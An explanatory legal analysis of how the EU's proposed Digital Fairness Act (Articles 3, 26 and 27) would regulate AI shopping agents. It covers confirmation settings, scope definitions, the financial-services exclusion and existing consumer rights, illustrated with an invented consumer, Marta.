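# AI shopping agents under the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

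## What AI shopping agents are and what the Commission proposed

An AI shopping agent is AI software that finds products and can order them for a consumer. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, proposed the first EU rules written specifically for software that concludes contracts on a consumer's behalf. The rules are a small part of the proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which also covers manipulative websites, influencer marketing, personalised prices and subscriptions. Articles 3, 26 and 27 matter most for shopping agents. They are not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, can still change or reject them.

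### One purchase, from request to payment

A made-up example shows who takes part in a purchase through a shopping agent. Marta, a consumer in Lisbon, has installed a shopping agent from Fetchwell, the agent provider, and stored her card details in it. One evening she asks it for noise-cancelling wireless headphones that cost at most €150 and arrive within a week, then puts her phone away.

The agent turns her request into conditions it can check: the type of product, the price ceiling and the delivery date. It then searches for matching products. Some agents operate a web browser much as a person would, opening and clicking on pages. Others exchange data directly with a merchant's computers, using shared technical standards such as the Universal Commerce Protocol or the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Busch (2026) points out in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that the difference matters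 legally because the second kind of agent bypasses on-screen buttons and notices.

Marta's agent gathers offers, reads customer reviews and product tests, and discards the models that cost too much or would arrive late. It chooses a pair at €139 from Ohrwerk, an online electronics shop and the merchant in this example. It enters her name and address and places the order. Paylark, a payment firm, charges her card and passes the money to Ohrwerk. Marta learns of the purchase from a notification the next morning.

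She is now dealing with three businesses: Fetchwell, which supplies the agent, Ohrwerk, which sold her the headphones, and Paylark, which moved her money. The sale binds her only if the law treats the agent's order as her own act, a question lawyers call attribution. Fetchwell and Ohrwerk may also have an arrangement that Marta doesn't know about, such as a commission on every sale. Under EU law, anyone who acts for business purposes is a "trader", so Fetchwell is a trader too, even though it didn't sell her the headphones.

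Europeans already use AI for the early steps of this sequence. Busch, a professor of European business law at Osnabrück University, cites a McKinsey survey from March 2026 in which 46% of consumers in the EU used AI tools to discover new products and 63% used them to compare offers or learn about features. Neither figure counts purchases that an agent completed. For those, Busch cites only forecasts. Morgan Stanley expects agents to handle 10% to 20% of online transactions in 2030, and McKinsey puts the worldwide value of these purchases at 3 to 5 trillion dollars by the same year. Both ranges are wide, which is a reason not to rely on either forecast.

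Agents that buy do exist, however. Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction in the United States against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, but a federal appeals court set it aside about three months before the Commission's proposal. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by Barry Scannell and Laura Casey of the law firm William Fry, describes the case. Judging by the evidence presented so far, the appeals court treated Comet's users, and not Perplexity, as the ones entering Amazon's systems. Scannell and Casey see a comparable premise in the Commission's text, that an agent following a consumer's instructions acts for the consumer. The parallel is loose, because the American judges were applying a computer misuse statute, and who may access a website is a different question from whom a sales contract binds.

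### The consumer law that already applies

Two EU laws would govern most of what happens between Marta and the businesses she deals with.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans business conduct that misleads consumers, pressures them or otherwise distorts their decisions. A general clause prohibits unfair practices, and more specific provisions cover misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive conduct. An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority need not examine their effect on consumers. The directive covers the time before, during and after a sale, and it applies to businesses outside the EU that target consumers inside it. It would, for example, prohibit Ohrwerk from advertising its €139 headphones with a false discount.

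The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 deals more with the contract. Before a consumer is bound, the trader must provide pre-contractual information, including the product's main features, the total price and the seller's identity. When ordering online, the consumer must explicitly acknowledge that the order creates a duty to pay, usually by clicking a button that makes this clear. For most distance purchases, the consumer then has a right of withdrawal, which allows 14 days to cancel without giving a reason. A newer provision also requires online traders to offer a withdrawal function, in practice a second button.

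All of this assumes a person at a screen. Busch calls EU consumer law "human-centric" and traces the consequences rule by rule. It is unclear whether an agent can give the acknowledgement of payment on its user's behalf or whether the user must confirm separately. Where the agent and the merchant's computers exchange data directly, there is no button, so the merchant cannot comply with a rule about how to label it. Busch asks whether the law should require software equivalents, such as a standard channel through which an agent can withdraw from a contract. Agents might also make mandatory information more useful, since consumers rarely read the long lists of it but software can read all of it and pick out what matters to its user.

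The law firm Freshfields takes a more favourable view of the existing directives in *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 6*. It considers them relatively ready for automated contracts because most of their wording does not depend on any technology, but it sees problems with particular duties. German courts, for example, ruled against "dash buttons", small devices that reordered a household product at one press, because the buttons did not properly inform buyers about the goods and the price. Freshfields goes further than Busch on the order button, arguing that traders who allow automated contracting should not have to provide one at all. Both nevertheless want the legislature to deal with duties that cannot survive a change of interface, such as the duty to label a button. A ban on misleading conduct can survive such a change, at least in its wording.

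### What the act would replace and add

Both existing laws are directives. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own legislation, so the 2005 rules exist in 27 national versions. In Germany, for instance, they are in the Act against Unfair Competition. A regulation applies directly, in the same words, in every member state.

The Digital Fairness Act would be a regulation that repeals the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive but keeps most of its substance. The European Commission says in the memorandum accompanying its proposal that the general clause, the provisions on misleading and aggressive practices and the list of banned practices all carry over. The Consumer Rights Directive would stay in force, though a separate proposal in the same package would amend it to reduce paperwork for traders. Marta's right of withdrawal would therefore still come from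 that directive, and a lawyer advising Fetchwell would have to consult both laws.

The Commission gives two reasons for turning the directive into a regulation while keeping much of its content. National versions have led to divergent interpretations, and the Commission wants to enforce consumer law itself in certain cross-border cases, which it can do only with rules that apply directly. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) treats the second reason as the real one. That reading has some merit. The 2005 directive already set a single level of protection that member states generally could not lower or raise, so a regulation would add less uniformity than the change of form suggests, but it would give the Commission much more power, including the power to fine companies.

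The new material is in Chapter III, "Digital fairness". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog counts nearly twenty fairly specific obligations there. One is a general ban on deceptive design, meaning online interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, often called "dark patterns". Others concern influencers, advertising based on personal profiles, virtual currencies in games, addictive features and subscriptions. Breaching any of these obligations would count as an unfair commercial practice in its own right, so an authority pursuing Fetchwell under the agent rules would not also have to show that Fetchwell had misled or pressured Marta.

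The proposed act would apply to offline as well as online trade. Its full title refers to "the offline and digital single market", and Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, call the shorter name a misnomer that understates the scope. A high-street shop would be subject to the same general ban on misleading customers as Ohrwerk.

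Existing law still applies to every trader. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reported on the day of publication that Parliament and Council had yet to discuss the package, and that businesses would have a year to prepare after the two agree on a text.

### How agents came into the text

Shopping agents were not an obvious subject for this act. In September 2024, the European Commission's president instructed the responsible commissioner to tackle dark patterns, influencer marketing, addictive design and online profiling. Parliament's resolutions added targeted advertising, loot boxes (paid game items with random contents) and in-app currencies. According to the Commission's summary of these mandates, neither the president nor Parliament asked for rules on software that buys things.

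The topic came up in a "Fitness Check", a review the Commission began in 2022 of whether its main consumer directives still worked online. The Commission published the results on 3 October 2024, according to its *Digital Fairness Act Proposal* page. The review concluded that the directives were still necessary but left gaps. One of the practices it examined was "automated contracting", which included printers that reorder their own ink, voice assistants that make purchases on preset instructions, and AI systems that choose and buy by themselves.

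The Commission had little evidence on that subject. Few consumers used such tools, and the reviewers conceded that data on actual problems was limited. Freshfields' detailed summary of the findings cites one survey, in which 15% of consumers said they often ended up with purchases or contractual obligations they had not intended. That figure describes ordinary shopping, so it shows at most that people lose track of what they have agreed to even without an agent. The rest of the analysis covered problems that might arise in future. Consumers might not understand what the software had committed them to, which suppliers it had consulted or how it chose among them. Suppliers that the software passed over without good reason would suffer too. Merchants might block agents for fear that buyers would later dispute contracts they had never personally approved.

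The reviewers suggested modest changes. Freshfields lists a duty to disclose in advance how a digital assistant selects products, a right for consumers to use such an assistant with a duty to inform the other party, and additions to the list of unfair contract terms. These additions would target terms that force automated contracting on consumers, restrict their choice of assistant or block assistant users without justification. Freshfields reads this as a plan to adjust existing directives rather than create a separate law on automated contracting.

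Busch wanted more than that. Busch's *Consumer Law for AI Agents*, published in July 2025, starts from the premise that consumers had so far used AI chatbots mainly to generate images and answer questions, and that the next generation would act. By early August, MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025) had brought the argument to people who follow the act professionally. It relayed Busch's warning that the reform agenda paid little attention to the "agentic turn" in commerce, which could leave consumers exposed and agent businesses without legal certainty.

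*Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025), a newsletter summary, gives the clearest account of Busch's demands. Busch wanted the act to name AI agents explicitly, so that nobody could read it as assuming a human decision-maker. Merchants should offer standard software channels for buying, cancelling and withdrawing, with consent signals built in. Agents should show users what they are doing, let them step in, and keep a log of their reasons. The legal tests for unfairness, which are based on how an average consumer would react, should address cases in which a machine reacts instead. Agents should also be protected against hijacking. The standard channels would let Marta's agent return the headphones as easily as it bought them, and she could see from the log why it preferred Ohrwerk.

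Public pressure can hardly explain what followed. The Commission's consultation was open at the time and had drawn more than 3,000 comments, but according to Tamim much of the surge came from video game players, whose most popular demand was that publishers stop disabling games they had already sold. Early in 2026 Busch, in *The Digital Fairness Act and the Future of EU Consumer Law*, still described agentic commerce as the blind spot of the political debate, even as payment systems for agents and a common protocol were arriving. Others had taken up the subject by then. The European consumer organisation BEUC called for clearer rules on AI contracting in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In May the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a Brussels think tank, brought officials and interested parties together to discuss whether consumer law was ready for agents. Busch's July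 paper grew out of that meeting. It is part of a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and others, though the views in the paper are Busch's alone.

According to the Czech trade journalist Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the impact assessment, the study in which the Commission weighs its options before it proposes a law, refers to Busch's work on AI agents. The reference is evidence that the drafters knew the work, but it does not establish that the articles came from there, and the Fitness Check had already raised several of the same problems. The proposal does meet Busch's first demand, since it plainly covers agents, and it goes some way towards providing the consent signals in the second.

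*Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert reactions from two days after the proposal was published, describes the act as the largest reform of consumer law in 20 years. Busch, who had campaigned for such rules, is pleased with the outcome and counts agents among the subjects that the EU's platform law and its AI Act leave unregulated. Sibony and three other legal scholars, writing on the day of publication, said they would consider in the following weeks whether the proposal would protect consumers well where AI agents are concerned.

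### Articles 3, 26 and 27 in brief

Marta's agent is legally an "automated system", which Article 3 defines as software that can act and decide with legal effect for its user, without needing human intervention.

Article 26 would place the main duties on whoever makes the agent available to consumers, in this case Fetchwell. When Marta first used the agent, she would have to pick a confirmation setting. According to Legal 500, she could choose to confirm every contract, only those that meet her own criteria, such as a price above some limit, or none. She could change the setting at any time. Whenever the agent had to ask for confirmation, it would first show her the essential pre-contractual information, including the price and the merchant's identity. If Fetchwell received a payment for proposing Ohrwerk's headphones, or had some other conflict of interest, meaning a tie to the merchant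 that could lead the agent away from her interest, the agent would have to disclose this and wait for her approval, even if she had told it never to ask. The article does not cover financial services.

Article 27 would relax certain information duties when software acts on both sides, for example when Marta's agent orders from Ohrwerk's fully automated sales system.

The articles come with recitals, numbered statements of reasons that guide the interpretation of an EU law but create no duties by themselves. According to the recitals, a consumer who uses an agent keeps all their consumer rights, even with confirmation switched off entirely. Marta could therefore still send the headphones back within the 14 days if they pinch.

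## Which software and which businesses are covered

Article 26 would apply to Fetchwell if its shopping agent counts as an automated system and Fetchwell is a trader that makes the agent available to consumers. Both conditions are easy to assess in Marta's case. It is harder to tell whether other tools and businesses are covered, partly because the Commission's definition of an automated system does not depend on AI.

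### The definition of an automated system

According to Legal 500, the Article 3 definition covers software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as a contract, without needing human intervention.

"Software" is the broadest element of the definition. It can run on a phone, on a company's servers or inside a household appliance. Scannell and Casey therefore read the definition as covering not only conversational assistants but any program that can reorder household supplies unprompted.

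The software must be able to both act and decide. A dash button sends an order, but the person who presses it makes the decision, so it would probably not be covered. A coffee machine that counts its capsules and orders more when ten are left is harder to classify. It follows a rule that somebody else wrote, but it determines when a purchase happens. A court might have to settle how much choice counts as a "decision."

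Tools that only provide information don't meet the requirement of legal effects. A list of recommended headphones doesn't change Marta's legal position, but an order does, because it commits her to paying €139. Concluding a contract is only one example of a legal effect, so software that cancels subscriptions or withdraws from purchases would seem to qualify too. However, few of the duties in Article 26 would be relevant to such software, because they mostly concern contracts that the software proposes.

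Those effects must also fall on the software's user. Ohrwerk's automated sales system concludes contracts, but its user is Ohrwerk. The system could therefore qualify as an automated system without bringing Ohrwerk under Article 26, which concerns systems offered to consumers.

### Why approving each purchase makes no difference

Dolejš reports that Marta's agent would still fall within the definition even if she told it to ask before every order. The definition uses the word "capable", so the test is what the software can do, whatever her current settings are. According to Legal 500's summary of the recitals, the definition includes AI systems that operate under human oversight.

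The structure of Article 26 supports the same conclusion. It requires that consumers be able to choose a setting under which they confirm every contract. If that choice took the agent outside the law's scope, Marta would lose the article's protection by picking the most cautious option.

EU data protection law uses a different test. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts automated decision-making. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines this as making decisions about a person by technical means without meaningful human involvement. A loan refusal, for example, is no longer purely automated if a bank employee genuinely reviews the application. That test suits a law meant to protect people from decisions that others make about them. A test of capability makes more sense for Article 26, whose duties relate to how a business designs and offers a tool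 that people use for themselves.

The capability test is harder to apply to software that can never complete a purchase alone. If an agent fills Marta's basket and opens the merchant's checkout page, but she presses the order button herself, she concludes the contract and the software arguably lacks the required capability. If she instead taps "approve" in Fetchwell's app and the agent places the order, the software carries out the step that creates the contract, and the definition applies. The two designs would feel almost identical to Marta. This distinction is an inference from the definition, but a provider that wanted to avoid Article 26 would have a reason to test it.

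### A wider definition than the AI Act's

The AI Act, the EU's general regulation on artificial intelligence from 2024, applies to "AI systems". A June 2026 note by the law firm Hogan Lovells highlights two features of that definition: autonomy and the ability to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Act's recitals add a "capability to infer", which roughly means that the system works out from its input how to produce a result. They also exclude software that only executes rules written entirely by people.

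Dolejš points out that the definition of an automated system in Article 3 of the Digital Fairness Act is not linked to the AI Act's definition. He cites the law firm Bristows, which concludes that simpler buying tools based on fixed rules may also be automated systems. The wording of Article 3 supports this conclusion. A program with the single instruction "if this coffee costs less than €8, order two packs" infers nothing, but it can commit its user to a purchase while she sleeps. Bristows is right to be cautious, though, since someone could argue that such a program makes no decision.

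The two laws' definitions therefore overlap only partly. Fetchwell's agent would meet both. The coffee program would meet only the one in the Digital Fairness Act. A chatbot that recommends headphones but cannot buy them would meet only the one in the AI Act, for which a recommendation is enough.

Fetchwell would have duties under both. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Hogan Lovells reports that the Commission's draft guidelines apply this to agents, which should identify themselves wherever they are likely to encounter a person. If Marta's agent emailed Ohrwerk's customer service about a late parcel, the message might need to be labelled as AI-written.

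The Commission could have used the narrower definition from its proposal for a Cloud and AI Development Act. That proposal, as quoted by Hogan Lovells, defines an "AI agent" as an AI system, or several working together, that uses tools to pursue goals and adapts to changing circumstances. This definition would have excluded the coffee program because it does not adapt.

According to Freshfields, regulators were interested in the growing use of technology in forming and carrying out contracts, whether or not it was AI, which may explain why the Commission covered more than AI. A good argument for this approach is that an unwanted order costs a consumer the same whether a neural network or a simple timer placed it, and that authorities would not have to prove that a product contains AI before acting. But the maker of a coffee machine with two buttons and no screen would have to offer much the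 same choices as Fetchwell. Sibony and colleagues list technological neutrality, the principle that rules should not depend on a particular technology, among the aspects of the proposal that still need careful study.

### Who would carry the duties

According to Legal 500, Article 26 would bind retailers with their own shopping assistants and providers of independent agents that buy from many merchants. If Ohrwerk put a buying assistant on its website, it would be both agent provider and merchant, and would have an obvious conflict of interest.

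The rules appear to cover companies even if they don't charge for their agents. A company that gives its agent away and earns commissions, or uses it to attract customers, still acts for business purposes and is therefore a trader.

Dolejš reports that the act would apply to every trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever it is established, and that a trader's size would matter only when an authority sets a penalty. Under Article 26, a start-up with three employees would have to give Marta the same confirmation settings as Amazon would. By contrast, Hogan Lovells explains that obligations under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, increase with the type and scale of the service.

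It isn't always clear whether a foreign company targets EU consumers. If Fetchwell were based in California but advertised in Portuguese and priced its service in euros, it would clearly be targeting people like Marta. An American service that she found by herself, and that made no effort to attract Europeans, would be a harder case. In a 2010 ruling on where consumers can sue, the EU's Court of Justice held that a business does not direct its activities to a consumer's country just because its website is accessible there. The court looked for signs such as language, currency and domain name. A court would probably reason similarly here. According to Xinhua, the parallel enforcement proposal would also require companies outside the EU to appoint a legal representative inside it.

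### Financial services

Legal 500 reports that Article 26 does not cover financial services. An agent that took out a loan for Marta or bought her travel insurance would not have to offer her the article's confirmation settings, although a bad loan could hurt her far more than a bad pair of headphones. The most likely reason is that the sector already has its own consumer rules, including special provisions in the Consumer Rights Directive for financial contracts concluded at a distance, but this is an inference.

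The rest of the act would still apply to banks and insurers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the package would remove Article 16e of the Consumer Rights Directive, which applies to distance contracts for financial services, because the new general ban on deceptive design would absorb it. The 2005 directive's derogations for financial services, which allow member states to impose stricter rules than the EU's, would also remain. National parliaments could therefore probably regulate agents that buy insurance, and Fetchwell might face different rules in Portugal and Austria.

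Article 26 might cover only part of a mixed purchase. Suppose the agent buys the headphones and adds theft insurance for €25. If the exclusion depends on the type of contract, which seems the most natural reading, the article would apply to the headphones but not to the insurance. Marta might have to approve the headphones but never be asked about the insurance. Paylark's role in the payment should not exclude the headphone sale, though, because almost every online purchase involves a payment firm.

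### Five borderline tools

These answers assume that the consumer is buying something other than a financial service.

| Tool | Would Article 26 apply? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that only recommends products | No | Inference from the requirement of legal effects |
| Printer that reorders ink by itself | Probably | The definition, as Bristows and Legal 500 read it |
| Browser agent that places orders | Yes | The definition |
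| Open-source agent that the consumer runs | Only if a trader supplies it | Inference from the word "trader" |
| General AI model inside another firm's app | Yes, to the firm that offers the app | Inference from "make available to consumers" |

A chatbot that only recommends would still be subject to the act's general ban on misleading consumers, so its provider could not pass off paid suggestions as neutral advice. Its position would change if it gained an optional "buy" function. An Italian dispute about the Digital Services Act shows how much a law's wording can matter here. Hogan Lovells reports that Italy's competition authority decided, in cases involving DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI, that an optional search function does not turn a chatbot into a search engine, although the communications authority had taken the opposite view. An optional buying function would probably meet a definition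 based on capability, so a software update could bring a provider under the duties of Article 26.

Whether a printer is covered depends on how its owner buys ink. A printer that orders ink whenever a cartridge runs low concludes a new contract for its owner each time. Under an ink subscription, the owner agrees once to regular deliveries, and the printer only reports how much ink is left. Only the first printer seems to fit the definition, even if the owner sees no difference between the two.

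A browser agent meets the definition however it reaches the merchant. The definition matters more for general assistants that fill in forms and book appointments, because software that can press any button on a web page can also press an order button. The provider of such an assistant could hardly avoid Article 26 by saying that it never advertised the assistant for shopping, and would have to add confirmation settings or block purchases. Hogan Lovells similarly advised AI companies to assess a service under the existing digital laws by its actual functions, not its label.

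An open-source agent is one whose code anyone may use and change. If Marta downloads one that volunteers wrote and runs it on her own computer, the software meets the definition, but there may be no trader bound by the duties. A company that publishes the code to win customers for its paid hosting looks much more like a trader that makes an agent available. But it would be odd to hold that company responsible if Marta deleted the confirmation step from her copy. The AI Act expressly exempts free and open-source systems, with some exceptions.

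Fetchwell may rent the AI model that powers its agent from an AI laboratory. In that case, the laboratory supplies a business, and Fetchwell supplies Marta. The nature of the duties suggests that Fetchwell should carry them, since it controls the screens where she chooses her settings and approves purchases. It is less clear who should carry them if Marta uses the laboratory's own assistant with a purchasing tool from another company, because neither product can buy anything without the other. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems under a different law, the AI Act, call for assessing linked components as a whole, according to Hogan Lovells. The same approach would make the combination an automated system, but it would not determine which company has to ask Marta for her confirmation setting.

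## How consumers set what the agent may buy

Article 26 would require Fetchwell to ask Marta, when she first uses her shopping agent, how much freedom she wants to give it. The article would also require Fetchwell to make the settings easy to find, record her choice and let her change it later.

### Setting up the agent

Dolejš reports that a trader offering an automated system would have to provide easily accessible and understandable tools for setting its parameters. The parameters could include a budget, preferred shops or a list of products the agent should never buy. A menu buried five levels deep would probably not be accessible enough. A slider labelled "autonomy, 0 to 10" might be too hard to understand, because a consumer couldn't tell what a seven permits. The maker of a coffee machine without a screen would have to put the settings somewhere else, most likely in a phone app.

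Marta would have to choose her confirmation setting actively, so Fetchwell could not preselect an option and treat her silence as agreement. The EU's Court of Justice took the same line on cookies in 2019, when it held that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. If Marta closed the screen without choosing, the agent could presumably still search for headphones but not order them. The rule is harder to apply to people who had already used an agent before the act began to apply, and a court might have to decide whether their next use counts as the first.

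According to Dolejš, Fetchwell would then have to confirm Marta's choice on a durable medium. In EU consumer law, a durable medium is something the consumer can store and consult later unchanged, such as an email or a PDF. A link to an ordinary web page is not enough, as the Court of Justice held in 2012. The record would matter if Marta complained about a €400 purchase and Fetchwell replied that she had told the agent never to ask. For the same reason, Fetchwell would be wise to send a new confirmation each time she changed her choice, even if the law required only the first.

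If Marta later changed the setting, the change would presumably affect only later orders. To undo last night's purchase of headphones, she would need to use her right of withdrawal.

The settings screen would also have to comply with the act's general rules on deceptive design. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the ban in Article 10 covers every trader with an online interface and refers to a list of designs that are unfair in all circumstances. Dolejš writes that the list contains ten dark patterns, including making consumers feel that the highlighted option is the only one and presenting a refusal as a mistake. Fetchwell therefore could not put "never ask me" on a large green button and hide the other two settings behind a grey link.

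*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) also lists repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions, which could matter long after a consumer first uses the agent. Fetchwell may earn more when purchases go through without interruption, so it would have a reason to ask "Tired of confirming?" after every order. The ban on such nagging would probably prevent that.

The Portuguese consumer organisation DECO (2025) asked for a principle of fairness "by design and by default", and for the act to clarify terms such as "consent" and "automated contract". Marta's express choice gives consent a fairly clear meaning here, but she has no protective default because all three settings are equally open to her.

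### The headphones under each setting

Suppose that Marta's agent finds the €139 headphones at Ohrwerk at eleven in the evening.

If she has chosen to confirm every contract, the agent asks her to approve the order. She is asleep, so the order waits until morning, and Ohrwerk may sell out in the meantime. But when she reviews the order, she might notice that the headphones are bright orange. She never mentioned a colour, so the agent followed her instructions and would have bought them without this step. Confirmation can catch gaps in the consumer's instructions as well as mistakes by the software.

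If Marta has chosen to confirm only some contracts, her criteria determine when the agent must ask her. The usual example is a maximum price. With a threshold of €100, the agent asks before buying the headphones, and with a threshold of €200 it buys them overnight. The threshold applies to whatever the agent is buying, unlike the €150 limit in her request, which determines which headphones it considers. Dolejš mentions a time limit on the choice as another possible criterion. Marta could let the agent buy without asking in December, when she needs a dozen presents, and go back to confirming in January.

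A price threshold on each order doesn't limit total spending, so an agent that may spend up to €100 without asking could place five orders of €90 in one evening. Marta would need a weekly budget to prevent this, and Fetchwell's settings might not include one. Legal 500 describes the criteria as ones "the consumer sets", which suggests that a single price field would not be enough, but no provider can build a menu for every condition a customer might think of. An agent that understands ordinary language could accept an instruction such as "ask me before you buy anything for the children", but it could misidentify which products those are.

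The Commission's idea of a spending threshold also appears in a data protection report described in iubenda's *AI agents are shopping on your behalf*, an article by a seller of compliance software. In the report's example, a person lets an agent buy up to a set amount, and the agent must ask before spending more. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* considers how a consumer could prove such a limit to others. The EU's digital identity rules provide for electronic attestations, and one of these could state that an agent may spend up to €100 on behalf of a named person. Marta's threshold might exist only in Fetchwell's software, where Ohrwerk could not see it, but an attestation would let Ohrwerk's system check what the agent may do before accepting an order. The attestation would need careful wording, because a limit on what the agent may buy differs from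 a threshold above which it must ask first.

Under the third setting, the agent orders the headphones at eleven and Marta doesn't have to do anything. It would have to wake her or wait only if Fetchwell were paid for proposing them or had another conflict of interest.

### What Marta would learn, and when

The agent would have to show Marta the key pre-contractual information before she approved the purchase, so a message that read only "Confirm purchase?" would not be enough.

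That information includes the merchant's identity, which is sensible because Marta may never have heard of Ohrwerk until her agent proposes it. The Consumer Rights Directive requires online traders to repeat some facts, such as the price, immediately before the consumer orders. It doesn't require them to repeat the seller's name, presumably because people who have clicked through a shop's website know whose shop it is.

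The information also has to be correct when she approves. If the price rises overnight from €139 to €145, it is still below her €150 limit, but she has approved a contract that Ohrwerk no longer offers. The agent should ask again, since otherwise it could buy on terms she hasn't approved, even though the setting made it ask her first. Fetchwell could avoid some repeat requests by letting her approve a small price range in advance.

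If Marta had switched confirmation off, this duty would not apply, because it arises only when the agent asks for approval. She might then learn of the headphones only once she had to pay for them. Existing law requires Ohrwerk to send her a confirmation of the contract on a durable medium within a reasonable time after the purchase, and no later than delivery. But the message goes to whatever address the agent entered, and an agent that also manages her inbox might file it away before she reads it. A notification from Fetchwell, like the one she saw the next morning, would be more useful.

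*Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, describes a paper by UK regulators that warns of people delegating purchases "in a manner they can no longer easily scrutinise". Someone whose agent orders from thirty merchants, and who gets thirty emails in different formats, would have this difficulty. A monthly list of everything the agent had bought would help more than another prompt.

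The third setting is also relevant to Busch's question of whether an agent can acknowledge the duty to pay. Letting Marta switch confirmation off would make little sense if every order still needed a click from her, so the proposal seems to be written on the assumption that the agent can give the acknowledgement. However, the acknowledgement rule is in the Consumer Rights Directive, and a cautious merchant would want the answer written there.

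### Rights under full autonomy

The recital provides that consumers waive none of their rights by using an agent, even a fully autonomous one. The shop Ohrwerk therefore could not argue that a person who tells software never to ask before buying has accepted in advance whatever it buys.

The recital hardly needs legal force of its own, because the Consumer Rights Directive already prevents consumers from waiving the rights it gives them, and contract terms that waive those rights are not binding. If Marta withdrew from the mistaken purchase in time, Ohrwerk would have to refund the price and the standard delivery charge. She might still have to pay a few euros for return postage and take the parcel to the post office.

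The recital is less helpful for purchases that come without a right of withdrawal. The directive generally gives consumers no such right for concert tickets or hotel rooms booked for specific dates. If Marta's agent confused two weekends and booked a non-refundable room, she would keep her existing rights, but they would not allow her to cancel.

Price is therefore a poor guide to when the agent should ask before buying. An €80 concert ticket can be harder to return than a €300 television. A rule such as "ask me before you buy anything I can't send back" would work better for Marta, if Fetchwell offered it and the agent could reliably tell which purchases it covers.

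### Would people pay attention?

In the expert reactions by Busch and colleagues, Busch said that the rules on shopping agents are meant to ensure that consumers have control over automated purchasing decisions. That fairly describes Marta's legal position, because Fetchwell could not decide for her how freely its software may spend her money. Whether she would use that power well depends on how people behave when software keeps asking them for permission, and there is much less evidence about that.

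Many people would probably be cautious at first. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) reports European research that found consumers seem comfortable with advice from AI, but most are not yet ready to let an agent control their money. If they acted on that view, they would choose to confirm every contract. However, attitudes to an unfamiliar product are a poor guide to what people do after using it for six months.

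The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, published a research paper on agents and consumers in March 2026, along with a guide for businesses, according to Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI*. iubenda relays two of the authority's points, that people may defer too readily to automated decisions and that high-risk actions call for mandatory confirmation. These are in some tension, because if people tend to accept whatever software proposes, asking them to confirm it protects them less than it seems to. Both can still be right if agents ask rarely and only about purchases that matter. Neither is a measure of how carefully shoppers read an agent's requests.

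How often the agent asks for approval matters. Suppose, with invented but realistic numbers, that Marta's agent places four orders a week, mostly for coffee, detergent and cat food. If she has to confirm every contract, she gets about 200 requests a year, nearly all of which she should approve. By spring she is tapping "approve" without looking, and she approves the unwanted orange headphones too. With a threshold of €75, she might get 15 requests a year, which is few enough to read.

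The second setting is therefore the most promising of the three, but it also requires the most effort from her. She has to decide in advance which purchases deserve her attention, and the first time she does this, she hasn't yet seen the agent buy anything. Busch describes a shift in focus from the moment a contract is concluded to the earlier moment when the user configures the agent. A careless choice at that earlier moment is more serious than carelessly approving one bad purchase, because it affects every purchase until she changes the setting. If her choice expired after a month or two, she would at least have to reconsider it once she had some experience.

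Busch's July paper also suggests that the law might have to require "circuit-breakers", such as renewed confirmation above a certain value or for certain kinds of product, which could help people who choose their settings badly. It argues that fairly light disclosure rules may be enough where a person reviews each transaction, but that agents acting alone need stronger design requirements to make up for the missing check.

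The proposal only partly adopts this idea. Marta could set a price threshold, but she could also remove it, and the only stop that Legal 500 describes as applying whatever her setting concerns payments and conflicts of interest. A compulsory stop at, say, €500 would protect people who switched confirmation off in a hurry. It would also frustrate someone who had deliberately told an agent to buy a €600 laptop as soon as it was back in stock. The case for a compulsory stop is stronger for purchases with no right of withdrawal, because the consumer cannot cancel them afterwards.

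### The comparison with cookie banners

Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the act leaves people with too much responsibility for protecting themselves against practices that companies design, test and profit from. The adviser objects mainly to Article 17, which covers addictive features such as autoplay and endless scrolling and would largely require companies to let people turn them off. The adviser fears a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing controls and repeated choices that annoy people until somebody proposes weakening the law.

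This criticism concerns the act's general approach. Domínguez de Olazábal expressly leaves the rules on AI agents for separate analysis, so the piece does not give European Digital Rights' verdict on Article 26. Some of its reasoning still applies to agents.

An off switch leaves an addictive feature running until the user turns it off. The Commission considered disabling such features by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Yet 58% of the consultation's respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. Article 26 is already closer to an opt-in, because Marta's agent could not buy on its own until she allowed it to.

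Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that an off switch should never become a defence for manipulation. Fetchwell might similarly argue that Marta had chosen never to confirm purchases. That defence should fail if Fetchwell had misled her, since the general bans on misleading conduct and deceptive design would apply alongside Article 26 whatever setting she had picked.

Of the worries about cookie banners, the one about repeated choices applies best to purchase requests. A cookie banner interrupts people who came to a website for something else, and they rarely notice any consequence of what they click. A request to spend €139 concerns Marta's own money, and she will see the result when the parcel arrives. She may well keep reading such requests for longer than she kept reading cookie banners, but probably not if she gets 200 of them a year.

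## When a merchant pays the agent's provider

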